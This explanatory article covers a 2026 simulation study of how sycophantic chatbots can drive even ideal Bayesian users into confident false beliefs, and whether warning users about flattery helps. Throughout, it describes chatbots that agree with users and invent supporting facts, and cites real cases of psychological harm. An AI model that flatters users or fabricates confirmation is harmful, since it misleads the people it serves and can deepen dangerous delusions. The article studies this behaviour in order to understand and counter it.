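# Warned users in the MIT model of chatbot sycophancy and delusional spirals

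## The study and its simulated conversation

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) used simulations to show that a perfectly rational person can become almost certain of something false by talking to a chatbot that sometimes flatters her. Simulated users who were warned about the flattery made this mistake far less often than unwarned users. But when the chatbot flattered in 10 to 50 percent of its replies, warned users still made it more often than users of an impartial chatbot.

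Kartik Chandra, Jonathan Ragan-Kelley and Joshua Tenenbaum of MIT and Max Kleiman-Weiner of the University of Washington built a model of how chatbot flattery could lead to delusional spirals. Journalists and politicians already blamed flattery for a run of alarming cases, but as far as the four researchers knew, nobody had described a mechanism precisely enough to test. They also used the model to test two remedies: stopping the chatbot from inventing facts, and telling the user that it may flatter them.

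The study deliberately models its user as an ideal reasoner who has no wishes and makes no errors of logic. If she still ends up deluded, bad reasoning and wishful thinking cannot fully explain why someone might come out of a long chat believing that the world is a simulation. Earlier researchers used ideal reasoners to study echo chambers and political polarisation, and found that both can arise even among people who handle their evidence flawlessly.

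### Why chatbots flatter

Sycophancy here means a chatbot's bias towards replies that agree with or validate what the user has said. A minor example is confirming a wrong sum. A conspicuous one came in 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, after users noticed that it had become "almost impossible to disagree with", as LaMontagne puts it in *AI Sycophancy*. A user who described a risky business idea would get a reply calling it sound.

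The usual explanation for sycophancy is the way chatbots are trained. Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developers tune it through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences as a score, and the developers adjust the chatbot towards answers that score well. If the people comparing answers favour ones that agree with the questioner, perhaps because such answers feel kinder or because they share the questioner's mistake, the score will favour those answers too.

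*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when tuning makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake. Tuning shifts weight towards high-scoring answers that the untuned model could already have given. Under light tuning, agreement with a mistake therefore grows if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Heavy tuning complicates this, because a few answers with extreme scores can dominate. If the untuned model almost never agrees with the mistake, tuning has almost nothing to amplify.

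They then checked how often the condition holds. For each of a set of factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. Next, they had a chatbot produce several candidate replies and keep the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates increased, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the rest. The pressure towards flattery therefore exists on some questions but not others, which makes it reasonable to simulate a chatbot that flatters in only some of its replies.

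### What "delusional spiraling" refers to

Chandra and colleagues use "delusional spiraling" to describe long chatbot conversations that leave the user highly confident of an outlandish belief. The press mostly calls this "AI psychosis". Some users became convinced that they had made a fundamental mathematical discovery, and others that they had witnessed a metaphysical revelation. The Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI, had documented almost 300 such cases when the paper was written. The paper also cites reporting that linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths and five wrongful-death lawsuits.

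"AI psychosis" is a media label, not a diagnosis, as Harvard (2026) reported in an interview with John Torous. He and two co-authors have sorted the cases by the chatbot's role: it may set off a delusion, amplify an existing one, help to write it, or be its subject. Psychosis can include hallucinations and disorganised thought as well as false beliefs, so Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer the term "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*.

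Nobody knows how common delusional spirals are. OpenAI estimates that 0.07 percent of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) converts to about half a million people. That figure counts anyone who shows these signs while using a chatbot, whatever the cause. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 61 percent of the cases identified by one large medical centre involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. This could mean that chatbots trigger psychosis in vulnerable people, or that people whose illness is just beginning spend a lot of time talking to chatbots.

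Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, and found markers of sycophancy in more than 80 percent of the chatbots' messages. But they selected logs that showed signs of delusion and had no comparison logs from unharmed users, so the figure doesn't show whether sycophancy caused the harm. Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

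A simulation can partly fill this gap. Researchers can turn the flattery up or down, hold everything else fixed, and count how many simulated users end up deluded. But a simulation also leaves out most of the phenomenon. The model of Chandra and colleagues tracks only how strongly the user believes something false, and omits the lost sleep, the withdrawal from friends and the attachment to the chatbot.

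### Why a warning looks like the remedy

If flattery misleads people because they mistake it for honest information, then warning them about it should help. Chandra and colleagues have in mind a campaign through journalism, public service messages or compulsory warnings on AI products. A user who knows that her chatbot may flatter her should notice when it keeps agreeing, grow sceptical, and give its replies less weight, as people do with a yes-man.

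A warning is also cheap and requires no change to the chatbot. There was already reason to doubt that it would work, since Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks, in widely reported cases, came to suspect their chatbots of flattery but continued to spiral. However, both men were under strain and may have failed to act on their suspicions, so their cases don't show whether a warning would protect someone who used it perfectly. Answering that question first requires a definition of perfect use of evidence.

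### Bayes' rule in odds form

The standard answer is Bayes' rule, which prescribes how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. It is easiest to handle in odds. A belief of 20 percent that it will rain tomorrow is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose that a barometer falls on 60 percent of the days before rain and on 20 percent of the days before dry weather. A falling barometer is then three times as probable if rain is coming as if it is not. That factor of three is the likelihood ratio, and the rule is a single multiplication:

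odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Odds of 1 to 4 become 3 to 4, a belief of about 43 percent. If a second barometer that errs independently of the first also falls, the odds triple again to 9 to 4, or about 69 percent.

Now suppose that the barometer's needle is stuck on "falling". The reading is then equally probable whatever the weather, so the likelihood ratio is one and the odds should not change. But the dial looks the same as it would if a working needle pointed to "falling", so an observer who does not know that the needle is stuck will triple her odds each time she looks, which is the correct update given what she believes about how the reading was produced.

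The unwarned user in the simulation is in roughly that position, with one important difference. Her needle moves to wherever she last said she thought it would be, instead of sticking in one place.

### One round of the conversation

The user wants to settle a question with two possible answers. In the paper's running example, the question is whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Each round has four steps.

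First the user voices an opinion, drawn at random in proportion to her current belief. If she thinks it 70 percent likely that vaccines are safe, she will say they are safe in 70 percent of such rounds and dangerous in the other 30 percent. She might open with "I'm having doubts about the flu shot". The random draw represents how a wavering person sounds different from one day to the next.

Next the chatbot draws two facts that bear on the question. Chandra and colleagues compare them to the day's headlines. One might report that a new study found no link between vaccines and autism, the other that a child had a severe allergic reaction after this year's flu shot. The facts reflect the actual world, so they favour the true answer more often than not, but any one may point the wrong way. The chatbot has no access to the true answer.

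The third step is the reply, which always makes a claim about one of the two facts. With some probability the reply is sycophantic, and otherwise it is impartial. An impartial reply reports one of the two facts, picked at random and stated truthfully, without regard to what the user has said. A sycophantic reply is whichever claim would most raise the user's confidence in the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. If she has said that vaccines worry her, it could be the allergic reaction, which is real, or it could be an invented study that did find a link with autism. A chatbot of this kind is a hallucinating sycophant. (Chandra and colleagues also tested a factual sycophant, which states only true facts but picks the ones that suit the user.)

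Finally the user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the next round begins with an opinion drawn from the new belief.

The sycophancy rate, π, is the probability that a given reply is sycophantic. The experimenters vary it between 0, where every reply is impartial, and 1, where every reply is sycophantic. The type of reply is chosen at random in each round, so at π = 0.3 about three replies in ten are sycophantic, in no predictable pattern.

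When the chatbot replies sycophantically, it supports whatever the user just said, even if she said the opposite in the previous round. None of these rules is designed to produce a delusion, so any drift towards a settled false belief has to come from the repeated exchange.

To update in the fourth step, the user needs an assumption about how the chatbot picks its replies, because the likelihood ratio depends on it. The unwarned user (Chandra and colleagues call her "naïve") assumes every reply is impartial. The warned user knows how a sycophantic chatbot picks its replies but has to infer how often the chatbot replies sycophantically. Everything below concerns the unwarned user.

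### The settings, and why twelve replies are enough

Chandra and colleagues label the true answer H = 1 and the false one H = 0. In the vaccine example, the true answer is "safe". The user starts by giving each answer a 50 percent chance of being true. Each fact favours the true answer with probability 0.6 and the false one with probability 0.4, and the user knows these probabilities. Each conversation lasts 100 rounds. The researchers simulated 10,000 conversations at each of eleven sycophancy rates, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

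A simulated conversation counts as a catastrophic spiral if the user reaches at least 99 percent confidence in the false answer at any point in its 100 rounds. The threshold stands for a level of certainty at which a person might do something dangerous, such as cancel a vaccination appointment.

The researchers say they chose these values somewhat arbitrarily, aiming for plausibility. Users spiral less often if they start out leaning towards the truth, or if the threshold for counting as spiraling is raised above 99 percent confidence, but the pattern across sycophancy rates stays the same. Changing the values can't fix the simplicity of the set-up. The main caveat in The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* is that a yes-or-no question and a flawless reasoner are very different from real beliefs and real users.

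The simplicity does have an advantage, which is that much of the unwarned user's fate can be worked out by hand. (The calculations in the rest of this section follow from the paper's definitions, but the paper does not present them.)

The unwarned user believes that each reply gives her a fact picked at random. A fact that favours the false answer, such as the allergic reaction, has probability 0.6 if vaccines are dangerous and 0.4 if they are safe. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and hearing such a fact multiplies her odds on the false answer by 1.5. A reply that favours the truth divides those odds by 1.5, so one reply of each kind leaves them unchanged. The change in her odds depends only on the lead, which is how many more replies have favoured the false answer than the true one.

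The simulated user starts at odds of 1 to 1, and each net reply for the false answer multiplies the odds she gives it by 1.5. One net reply takes her to 60 percent confidence in that answer, two to 69 percent, and four to about 84 percent. To be 99 percent sure, she needs odds of 99 to 1, which takes twelve net replies. Eleven bring the odds to about 86 to 1, and twelve to about 130 to 1, or 99.2 percent.

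With an impartial chatbot, the false answer almost never gets twelve ahead, because each reply favours the truth with probability 0.6. The chance of it ever happening is (0.4 / 0.6)^12, or about 0.8 percent, with unlimited rounds, and slightly less with a hundred. This rate, which results from bad luck alone, is the impartial baseline.

### When a false belief sustains itself

Flattery changes the odds of the next reply, and by an amount that depends on what the user already believes. Consider a user who is nearly certain of the false answer. She voices it in practically every round, so every sycophantic reply supports it. Impartial replies support it 40 percent of the time, by chance. The probability that the next reply confirms her is therefore

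π + 0.4 × (1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.6π

This exceeds one half when π exceeds 1/6, or one flattering reply in six. Below that rate, the facts that reach her through impartial replies tend to pull her back from the false belief. Above it, each round on average leaves her more certain of the belief, even though some evidence against it still reaches her. Chandra and colleagues use a much higher rate, 50 to 70 percent, as a rough figure for current chatbots.

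A user who is less than certain has a tipping point. If her belief in the false answer is p, she voices it with probability p, and the next reply favours it with probability πp + 0.4 × (1 − π). The tipping point is where this probability equals one half, at p = 0.4 + 0.1/π. Above that point she tends to drift deeper into the false belief, and below it she tends to drift out.

| Sycophancy rate π | Chance that the next reply confirms a nearly certain false belief | Belief in the false answer beyond which the user drifts deeper |
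|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | none |
| 0.1 | 46% | none |
| 0.2 | 52% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 88% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

At π = 0.2 the user is fairly safe at the start. She needs six more replies for the false answer than for the true one to pass 90 percent confidence in the false answer, and until then her belief tends to drift towards the truth. At π = 0.8 she starts close to the tipping point. One reply for the false answer raises her confidence in it from 50 to 60 percent, which is past the tipping point, while one reply for the true answer lowers it to 40 percent, and her belief then tends to drift towards the truth.

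The chatbot supports a true belief at least as much as a false one. Once the user is nearly certain of the truth, the next reply backs her with probability 0.6 + 0.4π, which is above one half at every sycophancy rate π. So a sycophantic chatbot strengthens whichever belief she leans towards, true or false, and whether she leans the right way after the first few rounds is largely luck.

### What happened to the unwarned users

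Chandra and colleagues plotted ten randomly chosen simulated conversations at π = 0.8, which split into two groups. In some, the user quickly became nearly certain of the truth, and in the rest, the user just as quickly became nearly certain of the falsehood. All the users started from the same belief, reasoned by the same rule, and talked to the same kind of chatbot.

Across all conversations, the rate of catastrophic spirals is close to zero at π = 0 and rises with π. It is already significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1 and reaches one half at π = 1.

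Occasional flattery can cause more catastrophic spirals at π = 0.1, even though a false belief cannot sustain itself below π = 1/6, because a spiral counts as catastrophic once the user reaches 99 percent confidence, and she may well drift back afterwards. The flattery makes unlucky streaks a little longer and more frequent, so more users reach that level. The number is still small. The calculation that gave a ceiling of 0.8 percent for the impartial chatbot gives about 3 percent at π = 0.1. "Significantly" here means that the difference is too large to be noise in the simulation, which is very low with 10,000 conversations at each setting.

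At π = 1, every reply is flattery and carries no information about the world. Neither answer has an advantage, so half the users end up on each side. The opinion a user voices first wins about three times out of four, so Chandra and colleagues slightly overstate its effect when they say it decides the outcome. After one round she is 60 percent confident in it, and four times in ten she voices the other opinion next and undoes the first step. Whichever side she ends up on, she is sure of it only because she happened to voice that opinion.

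### Is it the flattery or the falsehoods?

An obvious objection is that sycophancy may be irrelevant. A hallucinating sycophant makes things up, and a chatbot that makes things up will mislead people whether or not it flatters them.

To separate the effects of invention and flattery, Chandra and colleagues built a chatbot that makes things up but doesn't flatter. With probability π it makes a random claim, regardless of the facts or the user's opinion, and otherwise it replies impartially. Some users of this chatbot spiralled too, so invention does harm by itself. But at every value of π above zero, the flattering chatbot produced significantly more catastrophic spirals.

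In the first round, when the user is at 50 percent, the two chatbots are equally misleading. The chatbot that invents at random favours the false answer with probability 0.5π + 0.4 × (1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.1π. The flattering chatbot has the same probability, because when it flatters it backs whatever the user says, and she says the false thing half the time. For the chatbot that invents at random, the probability stays at 0.4 + 0.1π throughout the conversation. This is never more than one half, so her belief drifts towards the truth unless π = 1. For the flattering chatbot, the probability rises as her belief in the falsehood rises, up to 0.4 + 0.6π when she is nearly certain.

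The whole difference therefore comes from the loop in which the user's belief shapes what she says, what she says shapes the reply, and the reply shapes her belief. With the random inventor, what she says doesn't affect the reply. This matters even at π = 1, where neither chatbot passes on any information. Using the random inventor is then like watching a fair coin being tossed until one side is twelve ahead of the other. Within 100 tosses, the false side gets that far ahead about 23 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent with the flatterer.

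Batista and Griffiths, two psychologists at Princeton, reached much the same view of the loop in the same month in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026). They also consider an ideal reasoner who takes a chatbot's replies as honest samples of the world. Their chatbot's level of sycophancy is fixed, and it always produces examples that fit the hypothesis the user has just put forward. They prove that such conversations bring users no closer to the truth on average, while each user grows steadily more confident in her first guess. Even an unbiased reasoner goes wrong, because she assumes that the examples come from the world when they come from her own hypothesis.

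Batista and Griffiths also tested this on 557 people, who had three rounds to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers. Everyone started from 2-4-6, and an AI agent supplied a new example for each of the next two rounds. The rule was that all the numbers are even, but most people first think of something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. When the agent chose its examples at random, 29.5 percent of participants found the rule. When it was told to confirm the participant's guess, 8.4 percent did. With an ordinary chatbot, GPT-5.1 with no instructions on how to choose its examples, 5.9 percent did. Participants' confidence rose about as much with the ordinary chatbot as with deliberately flattering agents.

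Some of the finer comparisons are uncertain. Participants did better with an agent that set out to contradict their guess, at 14.1 percent, than with one that confirmed it, but the difference could be chance. More people also dropped out before giving a final confidence rating when the examples were random. Three rounds of a number puzzle are also very different from weeks of conversation about the nature of reality. But the large gap between random examples and those chosen by an ordinary chatbot fits the simulation, since participants learned most when the examples did not depend on what they had said.

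## What a warned user knows in the model

The unwarned user's only mistake is to take every reply as impartial. Chandra and colleagues correct that mistake and change nothing else about her. Their warned user, whom the paper calls "informed", knows that each reply is either impartial or sycophantic, and that the chatbot chooses between the two at random, with the same probability π in every round. She also knows how the chatbot produces each kind of reply, and that a sycophantic one may be made up.

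The warned user does not know the sycophancy rate, π, and nobody tells her whether a particular reply was sycophantic. Before the first round, she treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, so her average estimate is 0.5. After each reply, she revises her beliefs about both the answer to her question and the sycophancy rate.

### The chain of reasoning

Chandra and colleagues define her beliefs through a hierarchy with four levels, in which each party reasons about the one below. At level 0 is the impartial chatbot, and at level 1 the unwarned user, who trusts it. The sycophantic chatbot is at level 2. It works out how an unwarned user would react to each claim it could make, and picks its flattery accordingly. The warned user, at level 3, interprets each reply as coming from a chatbot that does this in some unknown fraction of its replies. (The paper's introduction calls this a "level-2"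 model, but in the paper's own numbering the warned user is at level 3.)

The hierarchy ends with the warned user, so she has the advantage of always reasoning one step further than the chatbot. The chatbot chooses its responses for a user who trusts it, even when the actual user is suspicious. A more strategic chatbot might occasionally contradict a suspicious user to regain her trust, but the chatbot in the model never does this.

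### What agreement and disagreement are worth

The paper does not state how much weight the warned user gives each reply, but for the hallucinating sycophant her rule follows from the definitions. Suppose for now that she knows π, which makes the rule easiest to see.

She has just said that vaccines are dangerous, and the reply supports her. If she is right, a sycophantic reply was certain to support her and an impartial one had a 0.6 chance of doing so. The probability of agreement is then π + 0.6 × (1 − π), or 0.6 + 0.4π. If she is wrong, an impartial reply had only a 0.4 chance of supporting her, and the probability of agreement is 0.4 + 0.6π. The likelihood ratio in favour of her view is therefore

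(0.6 + 0.4π) / (0.4 + 0.6π)

With an impartial chatbot, each agreeing reply multiplies the warned user's odds that her belief is true by 1.5, the same as for an unwarned user. This factor falls to 1.14 at π = 0.5 and to 1 at π = 1, where agreement provides no evidence because the chatbot always agrees. At π = 0.5, she would need 35 agreeing replies in a row to go from 50 to 99 percent confidence, while the unwarned user would need 12.

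Now suppose that the reply contradicts her. A sycophantic reply never does that, so this one must be impartial. The probability of a contradiction is 0.4 × (1 − π) if she is right and 0.6 × (1 − π) if she is wrong. The factor 1 − π cancels, which leaves a likelihood ratio of 1.5 against her view at every sycophancy rate below 1. (At π = 1 the chatbot never contradicts her, so the case does not arise.)

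The chatbot's disagreement is still as strong as evidence for a warned user, because flattery makes disagreement rarer but no less reliable. The last section compared the chatbot to a barometer whose needle moves to wherever the observer said it would be. If the needle points somewhere else, the barometer must be working at that moment, and the observer should believe it as much as she would any sound barometer.

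A warned user should give a contradiction much more weight than an agreement. One contradiction cancels almost exactly three agreements at π = 0.5 and about nine at π = 0.8.

### Five replies, worked through

In this example, a user says "dangerous" in the first four rounds and "safe" in the fifth. The chatbot agrees with her in every round except the fourth. The table shows her belief after each reply that vaccines are dangerous, first if she is unwarned, then if she knows that π is 0.5, and finally if she is the model's warned user, who has to infer π as she goes.

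| Round | She says | Reply | Unwarned | Knows that π = 0.5 | Warned, infers π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dangerous | agrees | 60% | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | dangerous | agrees | 69% | 57% | 56% |
| 3 | dangerous | agrees | 77% | 60% | 57% |
| 4 | dangerous | disagrees | 69% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | safe | agrees | 60% | 47% | 47% |

The unwarned user counts three replies for "dangerous" and two for "safe", and ends up leaning towards "dangerous". A user who knows the sycophancy rate hears the same replies but leans slightly towards "safe", because one of the two "safe" replies contradicted her and she gives it full weight.

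The last two columns start out the same, because a user who thinks every rate equally likely expects agreement as often as one who knows that the rate is 0.5. They then diverge because each agreement is a small sign of flattery. After three agreements, the warned user's average estimate of π has risen from 0.5 to 0.65. She therefore gives the second and third agreements less weight than she would if she knew the rate was 0.5, and she lowers the weight she gave the first.

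The contradiction in the fourth round lowers her estimate of π to 0.46, which makes the three earlier agreements look more trustworthy. That partly offsets the contradiction, so her belief falls by only five points, compared with ten for the user who knows the rate. The fixed ratio of 1.5 measures how strong a contradiction is as evidence at a given sycophancy rate. When the rate is uncertain, a contradiction also changes how much weight she gives to everything the chatbot has already told her.

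Inferring the rate strongly protects her from a chatbot that always agrees. If she voiced the same opinion in every round and the chatbot backed it every time, her confidence in it would never pass 60 percent, however long the conversation lasted. Each new agreement would add a little support for her opinion but also make flattery a better explanation for the whole run of agreement. In the simulations, her estimates of π tend to be higher when the chatbot flatters more, as Chandra and colleagues intended.

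### Where this kind of reasoner comes from

The warned user belongs to a line of models in which a listener asks why a speaker chose certain words over others. *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (Frank and Goodman, 2012) put this idea into the Bayesian form that became known as the Rational Speech Act framework. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) works through a typical case. A speaker has in mind a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and may use one word to pick it out. She says "blue", which literally fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well. But if she had meant the circle, she could have said "circle", which fits only that object, so a thoughtful listener puts the chance that she means the blue square at 60 percent. When Frank and Goodman asked people to bet on which object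 a speaker meant, the average bets had a correlation of 0.99 with the model's predictions.

That listener takes it for granted that the speaker is trying to help. A later extension drops the assumption that he knows what kind of speaker he is dealing with. Goodman and Frank, in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, write his reasoning as

P(world, speaker type | words) ∝ P(words | world, speaker type) × P(speaker type) × P(world)

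The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". If someone says that a kettle cost a thousand dollars, the listener infers both that it probably cost less and that the speaker tends to exaggerate to make a point about the price. The warned user reasons the same way, using the chatbot's reply (the words) to infer both whether vaccines are safe (the "world") and the chatbot's sycophancy rate (the "speaker type").

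*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) examined how people respond to evidence from a speaker with an agenda. In the experiment, 723 people judged whether five hidden sticks were longer than five inches on average. A contestant who could see all the sticks revealed one of them, and would win a reward if the judge decided on "longer" (or, for other participants, "shorter"). If a contestant who wants "longer" shows a stick of only six inches, a suspicious judge should conclude that there was nothing better to show. About two-thirds of the participants had said beforehand that a contestant would pick the most favourable stick, and on average weak evidence moved them away from the contestant's side. The rest were unmoved. The experimenters measured these expectations without manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways,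 such as attention. Still, many people can evidently discount what a biased source tells them when the bias is plain and the evidence comes in measurable strengths.

The chatbot is harder to see through than the contestant. The judge knows which verdict the contestant wants, whereas the chatbot supports whatever the user last said. Its replies also don't vary in strength, so a weak argument can't reveal its sycophancy. At any known sycophancy rate, its agreement can therefore become worthless to the warned user, but it never counts against her view the way the six-inch stick counts against "longer".

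Chandra and colleagues took the idea of counting levels from economics. Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) used it in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* to explain why people in experiments so often miss the solution that game theory predicts. In one game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. Someone who expects the others to guess at random, with an average of 50, will pick 33. Someone who expects a mixture of random guesses and 33s will go lower. Unlimited reasoning leads to zero, but real groups typically average between 20 and 35. Camerer and colleagues explain this by supposing that people take different numbers of steps of reasoning, and that each person believes everyone else takes fewer. An average of about 1.5 steps fits the results of many games.

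The warned user resembles a player in that hierarchy because she also faces a mixture of simpler opponents, in her case a chatbot that is sometimes impartial and sometimes sycophantic. But Camerer and colleagues assume that a player knows the proportions of the mixture, while the warned user has to learn them from the conversation. Camerer and colleagues also use their hierarchy to describe the limits of real people's reasoning, whereas Chandra and colleagues use theirs to define a user with no such limits.

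Studies of deception have also examined step-by-step reasoning. In some of the main cases in Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003), fully rational players exploit less rational ones and are never fooled themselves. Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2010), in *Pinocchio's Pupil*, tracked the eyes of people who stood to gain by exaggerating and found that they studied the pay-offs as a model of limited reasoning steps predicts. In the simulations, warned users can still become certain of a falsehood even though they reason one step further than the flatterer, which Crawford's result might suggest would keep them safe.

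### What "being warned" can mean

In ordinary speech, a warned user might know any of four things: that she is talking to an AI, that the AI makes mistakes, that it tends to flatter, or exactly how often it flatters. The table uses the model to compare them, showing how a perfect reasoner with each kind of knowledge would weigh a first reply and what she would believe after the five-round exchange above.

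| What she knows | Weight of an agreeing first reply | Weight of a disagreeing first reply | Belief in "dangerous" after five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an AI | 1.5 | 1.5 | 60% |
| It errs, at random, in half its replies | 1.22 | 1.22 | 55% |
| It tends to flatter, at an unknown rate | 1.14 | 1.5 | 47% |
| It flatters in exactly half its replies | 1.14 | 1.5 | 47% |

Telling a user that the chatbot is an AI changes nothing in the model, because even the unwarned user already knows that. Her mistake is about how the AI selects what to tell her. Some legal disclosure duties only require telling users that the chatbot is an AI.

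A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes makes the user more cautious, but in the wrong way. If she imagines errors unrelated to what she says, as with the random inventor of the last section, she discounts every reply equally. She then gives too little weight to contradictions, the only replies she can be sure are not flattery, and still gives too much to agreement.

The model's warned user has the third kind of knowledge, in unusually complete form. The fourth kind would spare her from having to infer the rate, but it is hard to see who could supply it. The weight of an agreeing reply falls from 1.14 to 1.07 even within the rough range given earlier for current chatbots, 50 to 70 percent. She would also need the rate for her own chatbot and topic.

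Nobody who reads a real warning knows as much as the model's user does. "This chatbot may tell you what you want to hear" does not explain how the chatbot chooses its flattering replies, how reliable its other replies are, or that its disagreement deserves full weight. Even a reader who knew all this would have to remember every reply and reassess the old ones each time a new one arrived. Most people also reason less deeply about other speakers than the model's user does. Goodman and Frank report that participants did no better than chance in several language games that called for extra levels of reasoning, and that about 15 percent showed signs of this reasoning in a more complex game.

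Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper bound on how well people can resist a sycophantic chatbot. The bound applies to someone whose only information comes from the conversation. A real user may be much worse at weighing the chatbot's replies, but she can also close the chat and ask a doctor.

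## How often warned users still become certain of a falsehood

Chandra and colleagues ran the warned user through the same simulation as the unwarned one. At every rate of flattery, the warned user became certain of the false answer much less often than the unwarned user. But when the chatbot flattered in 10 to 50 percent of its replies, she still became certain of it significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot. From 60 percent upwards, her rate of such catastrophic spirals fell again.

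These rates are all small. Chandra and colleagues plot them on a graph whose vertical axis ends at 1.5 percent, while the axis for unwarned users runs to 60 percent. At π = 0.5, the rate for unwarned users is about 30 percent, calculated by the same method that gave about 3 percent at π = 0.1. A warning therefore cuts the rate at π = 0.5 to a twentieth or less of what it was. (This figure and the other worked calculations below follow from the paper's definitions, but the paper does not present them.) Konigsberg (2026) reran the model in *The Sycophancy Externality* and found a similar drop, from roughly 45 percent of users deluded at a high sycophancy rate to effectively none.

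The range of 10 to 50 percent refers to the share of the chatbot's replies that are flattery, not the share of users who become deluded. At π = 0.3, about 30 percent of replies are flattery, but fewer than 1.5 percent of warned users become certain of the falsehood.

In the simulation, half of unwarned users end up certain of the truth even when the chatbot only flatters, and nearly all warned users avoid false certainty at every setting. United Nations University's *The Echo Chamber in Your Pocket* is therefore wrong to describe the spiral as "structurally guaranteed", however sceptical the user is at the start.

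### Why constant flattery does less harm than occasional flattery

An unwarned user's risk of becoming certain of a falsehood always rises with the chatbot's level of sycophancy (π), but a warned user's risk peaks at an intermediate level. Chandra and colleagues explain the decline from π = 0.6 by saying that at higher levels the warned user quickly detects the sycophancy and grows sceptical.

The table's middle columns show how much an agreeing reply multiplies the odds of a user who has worked out the exact sycophancy rate, and how many agreements in a row would take her from 50 to 99 percent confidence. The last column gives the number of contradictions an undecided user can expect in twenty replies.

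| Sycophancy rate π | Weight of an agreeing reply | Agreements in a row needed for 99% | Contradictions expected in 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 12 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.39 | 14 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 | 22 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 35 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 104 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | impossible | 0 |

At π = 0.1, flattery removes only one contradiction in every twenty replies, which the user could never distinguish from chance. At π = 0.8, she hears two contradictions in twenty replies instead of the ten an impartial chatbot would give her. Once she infers that the chatbot flatters her this often, agreement alone can't make her certain of anything in a conversation of 100 rounds, because she would need 104 agreements.

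At π = 1, no warned user in the model can enter a catastrophic spiral, while half of all unwarned users become certain of the falsehood. The last section showed that a warned user's confidence never passes 60 percent if she voices the same opinion in every round and the chatbot always agrees. Changing her mind doesn't get her past that limit, since agreements with one answer then offset agreements with the other.

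Chandra and colleagues use a rough sycophancy rate of 50 to 70 percent for current chatbots. Within that range, the warned user's risk begins to fall as sycophancy increases. A developer who cut a chatbot's sycophancy rate from 80 percent to 40 percent would protect unwarned users but could leave warned users slightly more likely to become certain of a falsehood. Warned users would also be more likely to become certain of the truth, because they would hear more real information.

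### Flattery compared with random invention

Chandra and colleagues also paired warned users with the chatbot that invents claims at random. Unwarned users had become certain of a falsehood more often with the flattering chatbot than with this one at every sycophancy rate (π) above zero. Warned users also did so significantly more often with the flattering chatbot in general, but at π = 0.8 and above they did so more often with the random one.

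The reversal occurs because flattery is easier for the user to detect than random invention. Flattering replies match her opinions, so she can catch them by comparing them with what she said. Random inventions are unrelated to her opinions, and she can recognise them only because they don't favour either answer very consistently. Without knowing the truth, she can't easily tell this from a run of bad luck. When most replies are invented, she also has few genuine facts to check them against.

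When π = 1, the flatterer cannot push a warned user past 60 percent confidence in the false answer, but a lopsided run of random claims can still look like evidence. If the first 25 claims all happened to favour the false answer, for example, she would be more than 99 percent sure of it. Such runs are rare, but they make the random inventor more likely than the flatterer to leave a warned user certain of a falsehood.

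That calculation assumes the user knows that the chatbot's inventions are random. The paper does not state this, but the low rates on its graph would be hard to explain otherwise. A user who expected flattery would take frequent contradictions as a sign that the chatbot was impartial, and would trust its random claims far too much. In the model, a warning about the wrong fault could therefore do harm by making a chatbot look more reliable than it is.

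### Where the ceiling comes from

The warned user's rates are low because of a mathematical limit that has little to do with the details of the simulation. A person who reasons correctly about the source of her evidence can become 99 percent sure of something false at most about 1 percent of the time.

The argument starts with the user's odds on the false answer, which begin at 1 to 1. Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe and the chatbot is impartial. With probability 0.4 the next reply favours "dangerous" and multiplies her odds on that answer by 1.5. With probability 0.6 it favours "safe" and divides them by 1.5. The average effect is

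0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × (1 / 1.5) = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1

So on average the odds stay where they are. They usually fall, but the occasional rise is large enough to balance the falls.

The same thing happens with a flattering chatbot if the user knows how often it flatters. When π = 0.5 and she says "dangerous", the chatbot agrees with probability 0.7, and she multiplies her odds on "dangerous" by 0.8 / 0.7. It contradicts her with probability 0.3, and she multiplies them by 0.2 / 0.3. The average multiplier is 0.8 + 0.2, which is again 1. It is always 1 because the likelihood ratio divides by the reply's probability under the truth, and averaging over the replies multiplies by that same probability, so the two cancel. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale.

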